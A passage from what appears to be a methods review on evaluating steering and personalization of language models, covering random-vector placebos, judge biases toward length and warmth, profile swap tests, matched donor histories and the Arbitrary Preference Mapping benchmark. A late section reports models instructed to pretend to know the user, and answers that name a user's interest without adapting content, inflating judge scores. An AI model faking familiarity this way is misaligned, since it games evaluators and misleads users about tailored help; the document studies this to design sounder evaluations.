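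On Gemma 2 27B, the random vectors lowered the log-odds of agreement by only 0.15 on average, and all three roles had clearly larger effects. On Qwen 3 32B, the random vectors lowered them by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The roles lowered them by about 1.7 to 2.3, which is only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The average random vector therefore had between a third and almost half the effect of a role. The sycophancy vector had the same problem. Kelkar and colleagues accept that part of the effect on Qwen may reflect general sensitivity to disturbance.

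The starting points may explain the difference between the models. Unsteered Qwen agreed with the user 84% of the time and Gemma about 60%. Noise that scrambles a choice between two answers pulls the agreement rate toward 50%, so it could lower Qwen's rate much more than Gemma's. If this is right, damage will look like success when a developer steers away from a default trait and like resistance when the developer steers toward it. A reversal test without a placebo would then overstate the model's resistance.

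Kelkar and colleagues also tried roles that should have increased agreement, such as Peacekeeper. On Gemma, which had room to become more agreeable, these roles raised the log-odds by an average of just 0.03. This wasn't a true reversal test, because the conformist roles used different vectors from the critical ones. The comparison was even worse on Qwen, where one conformist vector reduced the text to repetitive loops and the tuning procedure selected negative strengths for the other two, which steered the model away from those roles.

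With a preference judge, a placebo can help resolve the ambiguous case in the table of invented results, where answers steered to be 50 words longer won 54% of the time and those steered to be 50 words shorter won 31%. If answers steered with random vectors win 42% against unsteered ones, their log-odds are −0.32, which matches the damage explanation. If they win 50%, it is more likely that the judge penalises short answers without rewarding extra length.

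The match is only approximate, since vectors of equal size can do different amounts of damage. A developer should use several random vectors, as Kelkar and colleagues did, and report the coherence of the text for each kind of steering. The steering strengths must also match. When the researchers checked whether steered models still corrected false claims, they ran the random control on Qwen at ten times the strength of the Skeptic and Judge vectors. The control produced repetitive non-answers, but this doesn't show what a random vector would do at the same strength as the trait vectors.

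### Unrelated traits and neutral text

To test whether the judge would have favoured *any* change of style, a vector for an unrelated trait is a better control than a random vector, which may produce no recognisable change. For example, if steering toward formality wins as often as steering toward confidence, the judge may be favouring something the two have in common, such as a more polished tone.

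It is hard to find a control trait that is unrelated to the target. On Gemma, the Skeptic vector reduced the rate of agreement by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.9 points from the sycophancy vector. The Skeptic vector was made without sycophancy data, and the two vectors were almost perpendicular in the model's activations. A developer who had chosen Skeptic as the unrelated control would have wrongly concluded that the sycophancy vector had no specific effect. It is safer to pick several control traits in advance and measure how much each changes the target trait.

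For steering by prompt, the natural placebo is irrelevant text of about the same length. Blandfort and colleagues replaced a sentence about which group people preferred to save with one about which group listened to more jazz. In most of the models they tested, the real cues had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant ones. Llama 3.3 70B without step-by-step reasoning was an exception. The sentence about saving people shifted its log-odds by 1.63 on average, and the sentence about jazz by 2.94. Even adding a false sum to the prompt reduced GPT-5.2's preference for saving the poor over the rich by about 11 percentage points. Because a placebo prompt can have an effect of its own, the developer should compare it with no added text as well as with the real instruction.

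A compliment on the user's sharp eye makes the houseplant answer longer, so a judge that favours length may reward the extra words rather than the flattery. To test for this, a developer could add a neutral sentence of the same length to the unsteered answer, such as one about what pots are made of, and have the judge compare the flattering and neutral versions with the original. The neutral sentence should fit the context as naturally as the compliment does, or the judge may penalise it.

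### Answer letters and questions that move backwards

The format of a test can also make steering look more or less effective than it is. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied vectors at seven strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They summarised each result as the slope of a fitted line. The slope reflects both directions but hides any asymmetry between them. A model that moves only when steered away from a trait gets the same slope as one that moves half as far in each direction.

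They found that the effect of steering often depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No". On some sets of questions, these accidental features explained a large part of the variation in how well steering worked. The researchers had balanced the labels when they made the vectors, so the imbalance wasn't simply left over from the training examples. The imbalance also differs from an ordinary preference for one letter, because the letter affects how far steering moves the model.

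Later studies of sycophancy partly account for this. Kelkar and colleagues asked every question with the answers in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. This keeps the preference for A from biasing the average towards either answer, but reporting the two orders separately would also show whether steering worked equally well in both.

Even when steering works on average, many users may get the opposite of what they asked for. In the study by Tan and colleagues, steering moved nearly half of the questions in the wrong direction on several of the sets. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same for about a third of questions overall, and for between 3% and 50% depending on the behaviour. They tested only one older model, Llama-2-7B, on multiple-choice questions, so the rates may differ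 for newer models writing full answers. A study of steering should therefore report how often the trait moved the wrong way, as well as the average change.

Researchers disagree about whether they can predict these failures. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the activations for answers with and without the behaviour were clearly separated. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no meaningful relationship between separation and success across 50 behaviours. However, Braun and colleagues measured how much the two groups of activations overlapped, which also depends on how spread out they are, while the other study measured only the distance between their averages. Two groups with distant averages can still overlap a good deal, so both findings may be correct.

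### Warm and cold training

Steering by training needs its own controls, because retraining can damage a model whatever style it teaches. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide a good example of an opposite-direction control in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations to be warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. Warm training increased the chance of a wrong answer on factual and medical questions with known answers by 7.4 percentage points on average.

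To check whether training itself had raised the warm models' error rates, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If it had, the cold models' error rates should have risen too, but the changes ranged from an increase of 3 points to a decrease of 13. The warm models' shorter answers explain little of their increase in errors, since adjusting for length only reduced it from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

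This study measured accuracy, so a judge's bias toward warmth had little chance to affect the results. GPT-4o marked the answers for correctness, and the researchers compared its marks with human ones. A preference judge that favoured warmth might well have scored the warm models higher despite their extra errors.

The cold models aren't a placebo. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the two styles may differ in more than warmth, and conciseness is an obvious candidate. Cold training may also improve accuracy, as it seems to have done for Llama-70B, in which case the gap between warm and cold models overstates the harm from warmth. Training another set of models on replies paraphrased without changing their warmth would show how much of each effect comes from retraining alone.

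## Giving the judge a user profile, and swapping it for another user's

Reversal tests and placebos can't show whether an answer suited its user. To test that, researchers use a profile-aware judge, which is given a user profile such as "an experienced gardener who likes one-line answers".

The judge's own preferences still affect its choice. In the earlier formula, ignoring side effects, a judge with b = 0.8 for length will usually pick the short houseplant answer for this gardener only if m is greater than 0.8.

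### Can a profile overrule the judge's taste?

Ghate and colleagues built EVALUESTEER to test how well judges follow a profile. For each of 24 questions that touch on values, such as whether family is important, they had GPT-4o write two answers that leaned in opposite directions. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers at both extremes of four styles: verbose or concise, confident or tentative, warm or cold, and hard or easy to read. The contrasts are strong, with verbose answers averaging 218 words and concise ones 49.

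The benchmark has 288 simulated users, each with one of 18 sets of values taken from real responses to the World Values Survey and one of the 16 possible combinations of style preferences. There are six pairs of answers for every user, question and style, which makes 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 pairs. The answers in four of the six pairs express different values and may also differ in style, while those in the other two differ only in style.

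Four prompted language models and two reward models judged which answer suited the user. The full profile contained about 200 statements about the user's values and four about style. Given the full profile, even the best judge chose correctly less than 75% of the time, compared with over 99% when given only the relevant facts. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1, which wasn't one of the six judges, chose perfectly from the relevant facts. Still, it shows that ambiguous pairs don't explain the lower figure. The judges evidently had trouble picking out the relevant facts from a long profile.

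Reporting accuracy separately for users who share the judge's taste and users who don't would show whether the judge can choose against its own taste. Overall accuracy can hide this. A judge with b = 0.8 and m = 1.3 would choose correctly 89% of the time for users who want long answers and 62% for users who want short ones, an average of 76%. A neutral judge with m = 1.1 would score 75% for each group, so the two judges would have nearly the same overall accuracy.

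A more informative result from the study came from pairs in which one answer had the user's preferred values in the wrong style, and the other had the preferred style with the wrong values. When the instructions didn't specify which mattered more, the judges followed the style preference about 33 percentage points more often than the values. A fixed bias toward long answers, for example, can't explain this, because equal numbers of simulated users wanted long and short ones. The judges must have been using the style preferences in the profile. The imbalance persisted when the researchers cut the profile to four statements of each kind, so the length of the original list of 200 value statements doesn't fully explain it.

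The effect can be much larger when a profile states preferences outright. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had language models compare programming answers on behalf of four invented users, each with a list of preferences weighted by importance. GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor. GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. Both users had the same problems, worded identically, so the profiles must explain nearly all of the difference. In log-odds, the two results are −3.5 and 2.3. Half the difference is 2.9, easily enough to outweigh a b of 0.8.

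Six graduate students agreed with these judges 89% of the time, but only on a small set of comparisons that excluded cases where the judges had no consensus. When Itzhak and colleagues also rewrote the problems to suit each user, agreement between people and judges was low. The researchers accept that the shifts in that part of the study may partly reflect the judges' own preferences.

A sufficiently explicit profile can therefore override a judge's own preferences, but it also makes the verdict less informative. If a judge reads "this user wants long answers" and picks the longer answer, it has acted as a trait-scoring judge, and a word count would have given the same result. The verdict doesn't show that the user would have liked this particular long answer, with its paragraph on soil and watering. Showing that would take either a judgement about the content or the user's own opinion.

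### The judges' leanings without a profile

EVALUESTEER also measured what the judges chose when they knew nothing about the user. Besides the leanings on length described earlier, the judges tended to prefer answers that were colder, more formal and harder to read. The preference for cold answers doesn't necessarily conflict with other studies in which prompted judges favoured agreement, because warmth and agreement are different traits. GPT-4o was also instructed to produce text that was "extremely warm, positive, and caring", which could easily sound gushing on a question about immigration or abortion. The result doesn't show that judges would dislike a friendly sentence about a houseplant, and the benchmark doesn't test flattery.

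The result for confidence is less clear because the paper describes it inconsistently. In their results, Ghate and colleagues name only GPT-4.1-Mini as favouring confident answers, but in their discussion they write that five of the six judges leaned toward verbose and confident ones. The caption of the chart with these results lists verbosity and reading difficulty as significant leanings, but not confidence. Five out of six is the correct count for verbosity, so the discussion probably applies that count to both traits by mistake. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4.1-Mini favoured confidence and that the study didn't establish this for the other five judges.

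Even for GPT-4.1-Mini, the cause is uncertain, because the confident versions both added words such as "certainly" and removed hedges. Hedges were more than 20 times as common in the tentative versions as in the confident ones, a much bigger difference than dropping "probably" makes in the houseplant answer.

### Scoring well without knowing the user

A judge can do quite well on a personalization benchmark without seeing any profile. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and another that deliberately avoided them. A judge was correct if it preferred the first.

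The best judge, also Gemini-3-Flash, reached 75.94% on lifestyle questions, its best category, without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone. For example, one user with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most readers would expect in a good answer. The score alone therefore doesn't show how well the judge understood individual preferences.

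The two answers also differed somewhat in general quality. Human raters gave the preferred answers between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the category, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. These gaps are much smaller than the gap in covering the user's points, which was well over 3, but a judge without a profile could still use them.

Style may have helped too. Simple classifiers that used only features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "but" identified the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut because the best judges were more accurate, but guessing would be right only 50% of the time. Their stronger evidence is that paraphrasing all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points. Paraphrasing would remove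 distinctive phrases but probably not a difference in length.

Giving the judges a profile made them less accurate on average. The profile contained up to ten of the user's earlier questions and the background the user had supplied, from which the judges had to infer what the user would want now. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the level without a profile, when a separate model first turned the history into a short list of likely preferences. Given the user's actual list, Gemini-3-Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, though it had an advantage because it had written the answers from the same lists. Even so, the results match the pattern in EVALUESTEER, that judges can apply a clearly stated preference but struggle to extract one from a long record.

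The benchmark also shows why a profile-aware judge's accuracy means little by itself. A developer should run the same judge with and without the profile and report the difference. If accuracy is 76% both times, the profile has not improved it, though the judge may still be reliable.

### The same answers with a different profile

Comparing the judge's judgments with and without a profile still mixes two effects. The judge may use what the profile contains, or it may judge differently when given any profile at all. A *swap test* separates these effects by keeping the answers fixed and replacing the user's profile with someone else's.

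When the two users have opposite wishes about length, swapping their profiles is the shortcut from the worked example. If the profiles differ only in that wish, the judge's own preference for length and any damage from steering cancel, and half the difference in log-odds gives m.

In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a large swap test in October 2026 on 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese AI assistant, all from sessions in which the user had given negative feedback. The profiles covered age, region, education, stage of life, device type, how much the person used AI and how often they liked or disliked answers, but didn't state whether the person wanted long or short answers. Seven assistants answered each request with and without the profile. The judge was a reward model that the researchers had trained on comparisons by real users.

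When the judge had no profile, it preferred the answer written without one in 62.5% of comparisons. With the user's true profile, this fell to 54.8%. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of the shift. In percentage points, that gives

total shift = 62.5 − 54.8 = 7.7

due to matching = 57% of 7.7 = 4.4

due to having any profile = 7.7 − 4.4 = 3.3

The judge with a scrambled profile must therefore have preferred the profile-free answer about 59.2% of the time. Hong and colleagues conclude that the shift came from matching "rather than the mere presence of profile text", but 43% of the shift remained when the profile was wrong. A study that compared only the blind judge with the informed one would have overstated the matching effect by three-quarters.

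Matching contributed about 0.18 in log-odds. Unlike an opposite profile, a scrambled one will sometimes agree with the user's wishes and sometimes not, so its matching effect should average out near zero. The 0.18 is therefore roughly m and doesn't need halving.

The true figure may be somewhat higher, for two reasons. A scrambled profile can still match the user in several ways by chance, especially since nearly two-thirds of the users belonged to the two groups that rarely gave feedback. In 63.2% of cases, the judge could also read earlier turns of the conversation, which reveal something about the user whatever the profile contains. Personalized answers won 50.2% of comparisons when there was no earlier conversation and 41.2% when there was some. Hong and colleagues suggest that profiles and conversations provide some of the same information.

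Even with the true profile, the personalized answer won only 45.2% of comparisons overall. It won 62.8% for users who gave a lot of feedback and 61.3% for critical users, but less than 40% for those who gave little or none. Weighting the five groups equally raises the overall figure to 49.9%, so whether personalization appears harmful or neutral depends on the mix of users. The share of the shift due to matching ranged from 34% for silent users to 66% for the most expressive. The judge gave these verdicts on behalf of each group, and the users themselves didn't rate the new answers.

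### Does the judge understand the profile?

A swap test can detect whether answers match the user only if the judge can infer what a profile implies. Hong and colleagues tested this with 800 pairs of answers for which they knew the user's choice. The pairs fell into four equal groups, according to whether the better answer recognised the user's current state, inferred an unstated need, suited the user's style or respected a long-term preference.

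Profiles helped mainly on the style pairs, where all 19 judges became more accurate, by 10.7 percentage points on average. Average changes in the other three groups were between −1.9 and +1.7 points. Without a profile, the 18 prompted judges had averaged 53.6% on style, barely better than guessing. Human annotators reached 80.7%, although the study's protocol had them read only the dialogue and the answers. The conversations evidently contained clues to the user's taste that the judges missed.

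Adding user profiles raised the trained judge's accuracy over all 800 pairs from 76.9% to 81.9%. To test whether the judge was using the profiles' content, the researchers replaced them with text that had the form of a profile but no information. Accuracy then differed by 0.1 points from its level without a profile. Reversing all seven parts of the profile changed accuracy by 7.26 points overall and by 17.36 points on the style pairs. Changing only the person's expertise changed accuracy on the style pairs by 10.96 points, while changing the region had almost no effect.

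The placebo result may be compatible with the swap test, in which a wrong profile produced almost half of the full shift. Unlike an empty profile, a wrong one still describes a plausible person, which may make the judge more receptive to tailored answers. The swap test also measures changes in the judge's choices, while the placebo test measures its accuracy. If any profile makes the judge slightly more favourable to short answers, its choices will shift, but its accuracy may not change if users prefer the short answer about half the time. A developer who wants to measure matching should therefore use another person's profile as the control, not a blank one.

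Hong and colleagues conclude that the judge responds to the content of profiles but may not interpret every part correctly. A stricter test of whether it favoured answers suited to the user's technical skill found no significant effect in 258 pairs, with a slightly negative estimate of −2.3 points. A swap test can't rule out this kind of error. A judge that favours short, simple answers for every retired user would show a clear effect, even though many of those users would want something else.

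### Shorter answers can hide a benefit

The assistants in UXBench Pro often wrote shorter answers when given a user profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the less the judge favoured the personalized versions (the correlation across assistants was 0.96). GPT-5.5 was the only assistant that didn't consistently shorten its answers, and the only one whose personalized versions won in all five user groups, with win rates from 57% to 72%.

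There are at least two explanations. The assistants may have cut material that users needed, in which case the judge was right to mark the answers down. Or the judge may favour length, and have taken off more for shortening than it added for a real improvement in fit. The correlation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and with only seven assistants, one unusual model such as GPT-5.5 can strongly influence it.

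If the second explanation is right, the study might have reported a modest benefit from personalization instead of a loss had the answers kept their original length. Without a profile, the judge chose the personalized answer 37.5% of the time, which is −0.51 in log-odds. If shortening caused all of this deficit, the same adaptations at the original length would have won about 54% of the time, because only the matching effect of 0.18 would remain.

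Some of these users probably did want shorter answers. Verbosity and formatting problems accounted for 34.7% of the failures in the benchmark, compared with 6.8% for factual errors. The judge accepted only 32.8% of new answers in cases where the original was too verbose, compared with 54.8% where it had a factual error. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that verbosity is hard for assistants to fix, but the rate would also be low if the judge undervalued brevity and rejected good repairs.

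A developer can test this by asking the assistant for personalized answers of the same length as the originals. This would be unfair to users who mainly want short answers, because it removes the adaptation they care about most. For them, it is better to keep the short answer and have the judge score it again with another user's profile, since the judge's preference for length then affects both scores equally.

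### When another user's history is about something else

Many systems have no written profile and rely on a record of the user's past activity. Swapping these records changes more than the user's preferences. If a developer replaces the gardener's history with a tax lawyer's, an answer about houseplants may look less suitable only because the lawyer never asked about plants.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this matters on a task with known answers, so no judge's taste could affect the score. A model had to assign each of 1,605 news articles to one of 15 categories, using six earlier articles associated with the same user. The researchers trained the model with each user's own history, then gave it other histories without retraining it.

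The replacement histories were increasingly similar to the original. The first was a random user's history, and the second came from a user with similar articles. The closest matches were *composites*, artificial histories made of articles from several other people. In the strictest version, each article in the composite had the same category as the one it replaced and similar text.

They also trained a separate model without any history. This *trained no-history comparison* is fairer than removing the history from a model that has learned to depend on it. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs, with differences in percentage points.

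| History given to the model | Accuracy | Difference from the user's own history | Difference from the model trained without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | 0 | +2.3 |
| Composite with matching categories | 78.4% | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | −3.6 | −1.3 |
| None, but the model was trained with history | 74.5% | −4.8 | −2.6 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | −10.1 | −7.9 |

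The usual swap test, which replaces a user's history with a random user's, overstates the value of knowing the user. The swap lowers accuracy by 10.1 points, but the user's own history improved accuracy by only 2.3 points over a model trained without one. The other 7.9 points are harm from a misleading history. Removing the history at test time also overstates its value, at 4.8 points, because the model had not learned to work without it.

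Most of the drop reflects the topics in the histories. When the researchers reduced each history to its six category labels, accuracy was 8.7 points higher with the user's own labels than with a random user's, which is 86% of the original gap. Showing the same model the history instead of hiding it raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the correct category appeared among the six articles, and slightly lowered it otherwise. The model seems to have learned mainly which subjects each person's articles covered.

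The composite reduced the advantage of the user's own history to 0.9 points. Three training runs are too few to be certain that even this advantage is real. One method of calculating the 95% confidence interval gives 0.1 to 1.8 and another gives −0.3 to 2.1.

### Users the model has seen before

A model can also do well with a user's history because it was trained on that user's data. All 323 users in the main test appeared in the full training data. To check for this, Romanova and colleagues divided the users into two halves, trained on each half separately and tested on both.

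For users in the training half, the model did 3.2 points better with their own history than with a similar user's. For the other users, the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The random swap still lowered performance by 7.9 points for these new users, so using it alone would have made personalization look strong when the stricter comparison showed little or no effect. This doesn't prove that the rest of the training users' advantage came from memorization, because each of these models had only half the users to learn from, and the interval is compatible with a small benefit for new users.

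The same problem can affect a judge. A reward model trained on one person's past choices may recognise their history and repeat what it learned about them, but be unable to infer anything from a new person's history. Developers who want to claim that a judge can interpret profiles should test it on people whose choices were not in its training data.

The size of these effects may not carry over to other settings. The news task is an old one that the benchmark's maintainers have since replaced, and the model was small. On four other tasks, including predicting product ratings and writing headlines, changing whose history the model had made almost no difference, so there was nothing to grade. In a small trial on tagging films for new users, a similar user's history seemed to help as much as the user's own. Accuracy was 50.1% with a similar user's history, 50.0% with the user's own and 45.1%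 with none.

### Choosing a matched donor

The best donor for a swap test resembles the user in everything except the preference being tested. Romanova's strictest composites match the user's categories too. Since the model has to predict the category, these composites preserve much of what was distinctive about the user. The small remaining gap therefore means that most of what the model had learned about a person was also available from other people's articles on the same subjects, not that users hardly differ.

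Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) match records less strictly in *Less Is Personal*. They replace a record in the user's history with another person's record that has a similar subject, length, date and relevance to the current request. They don't match on what the person did. If the task is to predict star ratings, the replacement is a similar review by another customer, with whatever rating that customer gave. This changes the preference while keeping the situation roughly the same.

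On an index averaged over six tasks, with the user's own history set at 100, a matched record from another user scored 99.1 and a random one scored 98.5. On a more sensitive measure, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, the user's own history produced a gain of 0.041 per token over no history, and the matched record produced more than half of that gain, 0.024. The method couldn't find a suitable match for 12.5% of records, and these may include the most unusual users, for whom personalization could matter most.

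For the houseplant question, a good donor would be another gardener with similar experience and a similar plant who differs only in wanting short answers. Such pairs are hard to find among real users, because people who want short answers may also be older, busier or more expert. Assigning the wishes at random removes the need to find such pairs.

### Useful to the user, or specific to the user

A history can be useful without being specific to the user. In the news task, the composite histories, made up entirely of articles from other people, helped about as much as the user's own history and more than no history. A developer could reasonably use such a system, but should describe it as adapting to a topic or group, not to an individual.

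A large drop in accuracy after a swap can look like strong evidence of personalization even when personalizing doesn't improve accuracy. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, tested video recommenders that learn how much weight each user gives to images, sound and text. Swapping these weights between users lowered one system's accuracy at ranking videos by 4.64 percentage points, but even with each user's own weights, the system was 0.69 points less accurate than one that used the same weights for everyone.

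Swapping had this effect because the system calculated each user's weights from the same internal description that it used to predict which videos the person liked. The two parts had adapted to each other during training, so combining one user's weights with another user's description disrupted the predictions. When the researchers gave the weights a separate description, the effect of swapping almost disappeared. Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting how the user's own setting compares both with another user's and with the best single setting for everyone.

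Evaluations of steering also need both a swap test and a comparison of personalized steering with a single setting for everyone. The judge's preference for the trait cancels out in a swap test with fixed answers, but it biases the second comparison. In the earlier worked example, giving each user the length they prefer wins an average of 54% of comparisons, while giving both users long answers wins an average of 69%, so the judge makes the single setting look much better. A neutral judge with the same matching effect would give personalized steering 55% and long answers for everyone 50%. The second comparison therefore needs known answers, ratings from the users themselves, or a judge with little preference for the trait.

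## Randomizing which users want which traits

Researchers can assign preferences to users themselves instead of finding real users who differ in only one preference. Spohn and colleagues did this in May 2026 with the *Arbitrary Preference Mapping* (APM) benchmark. They invented users who write prompts in a recognisable style, then randomly chose which style of answer each kind of user wants.

Randomizing what users want would not by itself remove the effect of a judge's own preferences. In the worked example, half the users wanted short answers, but the judge still picked long answers 69% of the time, regardless of what the user wanted. Spohn and colleagues therefore also changed the judge's task. Their judge scores the trait without being told what the user wants, and a formula then counts that score for or against the answer, depending on the user's preference.

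### From a user's prompts to a reward

The benchmark has two lists of ten traits. *User attributes*, such as verbose, enthusiastic, anxious or tech-savvy, describe how a person writes prompts. *Response principles*, such as elaborate, casual, gentle or acknowledging uncertainty, describe answers. The principles therefore include rough counterparts to length and confidence, but not to flattery.

A test runs as follows:

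1. Each user gets one attribute, which their prompts either show or avoid. The language model gpt-oss-120b rewrites two neutral prompts in that style, and these become the user's history. An anxious user might write, "I'm a bit nervous about repotting my houseplant."
2. The researchers draw a hidden table of numbers, C, which links each attribute to one principle with a plus or minus sign. In one draw, anxious users want elaborate answers. In another, they want answers that are anything but casual. Users who avoid the attribute want the opposite.
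3. The system under test reads the history and answers a new prompt.
4. The judge, also gpt-oss-120b, scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each principle.

The reward for an answer y is then

r = sum over all attributes i and principles j of C(j,i) × a(i) × J(j,y)

Here a(i) is +1 if the user shows attribute i, −1 if the user avoids it and 0 otherwise, and J(j,y) is the judge's score for principle j. With one attribute per user, only one term is left. An answer that scores 8 for elaborateness then earns 8 if the user wants elaborate answers and −8 if the user wants the opposite.

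A system isn't given C, but it can learn about it from 4,000 training users whose preferences are labelled. Stereotypes don't help, because anxious users in the benchmark, for example, are just as likely to want harsh answers as gentle ones, even though anxious people may well want gentle answers in real life.

### Why ignoring the user earns nothing

Spohn and colleagues prove that a system that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge. The proof is short:

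- The reward is a sum of terms of the form C(j,i) × a(i) × J(j,y).
- The researchers draw C independently of the user, the prompt and the answer, so the average of each term equals the average of C(j,i) times the average of a(i) × J(j,y).
- Each C(j,i) averages zero, because plus and minus are equally likely.
- Every term therefore averages zero, and so does the sum.

No step requires the judge's scores to be accurate. The judge can overrate length by any amount, provided its scores don't depend on C. A judge that sees the user's profile would break this condition, because its scores would depend on what the user wanted.

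The same argument applies to some systems that do read the history. If a system recognises an anxious user and responds gently by default, its answer is still independent of C and its reward still averages zero. Only a system that has learned something about the mapping can average above zero.

A 50% win rate needs a stronger condition than an average weight of zero. An answer that ignores the user wins if its reward is higher than that of a reference answer that also ignores the user. Suppose a user's wish for length had a weight of +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The average would be zero, but a longer answer would win only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore require symmetry, meaning that for any user, every set of wishes is as likely as its opposite. Reversing the wishes turns each win into a loss, so wins and losses are equally likely. Counting a tie as half a win then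 gives exactly 50%.

Plus and minus signs chosen with equal probability meet this condition. So do weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, which link every attribute to every principle. The researchers also tried these weights and got similar results.

### A judge that always overrates length

A smaller version with one trait and two users shows how the bias cancels. A coin toss decides whether each user wants long or short answers. The judge adds 2 points to every length score, so a long answer that deserves 7 gets 9, a usual answer that deserves 5 gets 7, and a short answer that deserves 3 gets 5. The table shows how much more reward each system earns per user than the usual answers would.

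| Who wants long answers | Long answers for both users | Each user's preferred length |
|---|---|---|
| Both users | +2 | +2 |
| Only the first | 0 | +2 |
| Only the second | 0 | +2 |
| Neither | −2 | +2 |
| Average | 0 | +2 |

Sending everyone long answers gains nothing on average, while the system with access to each user's preference gains the full 2 points. The judge's extra points cancel because the usual answer gets them too. But if both coin flips assign a preference for long answers, the system that sends everyone long answers wins every comparison, so a single random assignment can be badly misleading.

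### Pretending to know the user

A model can earn a high personalization score by pretending to know the user. In the full experiment, Spohn and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 prompts with no added instruction, with an instruction to pretend to know the user, and with an instruction to be warm. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B answered the same prompts with no added instruction. Neither model had any information about a user. The judge scored personalization both without a profile and with an invented persona to check against.

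| Answers | Quality | Personalization, no profile | Personalization, with persona | Sign-balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.06 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 5.52 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, pretending to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 1.78 | 5.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 1.10 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.98 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 5.40 |

Giving the judge a persona made it much harder to fool, though pretending still more than doubled the score. The scale starts at 1, so for the average to be 0.81, some of the recorded scores must have been zero. Small differences in that column therefore deserve little weight.

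Warmth alone doubled the personalization score when the judge had no profile. A developer who steered a model toward warmth could therefore appear to have personalized it. The small model's personalization scores were 16% to 30% lower than the large model's, depending on what the judge was given. Neither model had any information about the user, so general quality evidently raised the judge's scores.

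The *sign-balanced score* applies the benchmark's idea to single answers. For each prompt and principle, a coin toss decides whether the judge's score s stays as it is or becomes 11 − s. The two possibilities average 5.5, so any answer written without knowledge of the user should score about 5.5 overall. Each row of the table uses 1,000 coin tosses. With the usual spread in the judge's scores, chance alone would move a row by about 0.09, and all four results are within about that distance of 5.5. The pretence didn't raise the score, as the mathematics requires. The experiment couldn't show whether real personalization raises the score, because none of the models had any information about the user.

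Models also fake familiarity when they do have information about the user. Zhang and colleagues describe answers that open with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning" but don't adapt the content. Several open-weight judges rated answers higher when they mentioned a user's attribute, while human raters scored answers with and without such mentions almost equally (a gap of 0.03 on a five-point scale). Claude Sonnet 4.6 went too far the other way, rating answers with these mentions 0.39 lower. The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own answers also tended to reward this most as judges, but this finding is tentative because it rests on only five models.

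### Routing, retrieval and the oracle

Spohn and colleagues tested three ways to personalize answers. *Routing* uses a small classifier to predict from the user's history which principle matters to them and in which direction. The language model then writes its answer to fit that principle. *Retrieval* finds three similar training users and gives the model either examples or a summary of what those users liked. *Prompt optimization* replaces a written instruction with a learned string of numbers derived from the user's history. For comparison, an *oracle* routes each user to the correct principle.

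The table gives the ratio of wins to losses, with the standard deviation across ten random mappings. A ratio of 1 means no personalization.

| System | Qwen-3.5-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Not personalized | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Retrieval with examples | 1.17 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.07 |
| Retrieval with a summary | 1.16 ± 0.08 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| Prompt optimization | not reported | 1.00 ± 0.06 |
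| Routing | 1.79 ± 0.19 | 1.40 ± 0.09 |
| Oracle | 2.88 ± 0.27 | 1.64 ± 0.15 |

Of the comparisons that weren't ties, routing on Qwen won about 64%, retrieval 54% and the oracle 74%. With ten mappings, the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 1.65 to 1.93 for routing and 1.11 to 1.23 for retrieval with examples. The interval for the unpersonalized model, 0.98 to 1.10, includes 1, as expected. Retrieval therefore probably helped Qwen a little, but it didn't help Llama. The researchers think the smaller model couldn't interpret the examples.

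Routing improved with longer user histories and with more training users. On Qwen, its ratio rose from 1.52 with one prompt in the history to 2.21 with four, and from 1.23 with 500 training users to 1.79 with 4,000. Retrieval hardly improved with more training users.

Even the oracle lost about a quarter of its decided comparisons on Qwen. Some prompts, such as short factual questions, leave little room for style, and a model told to be gentle may not become noticeably gentler. The oracle is also not a strict upper limit, since routing reached 3.78 and the oracle 3.23 when the researchers cut both lists to four traits.

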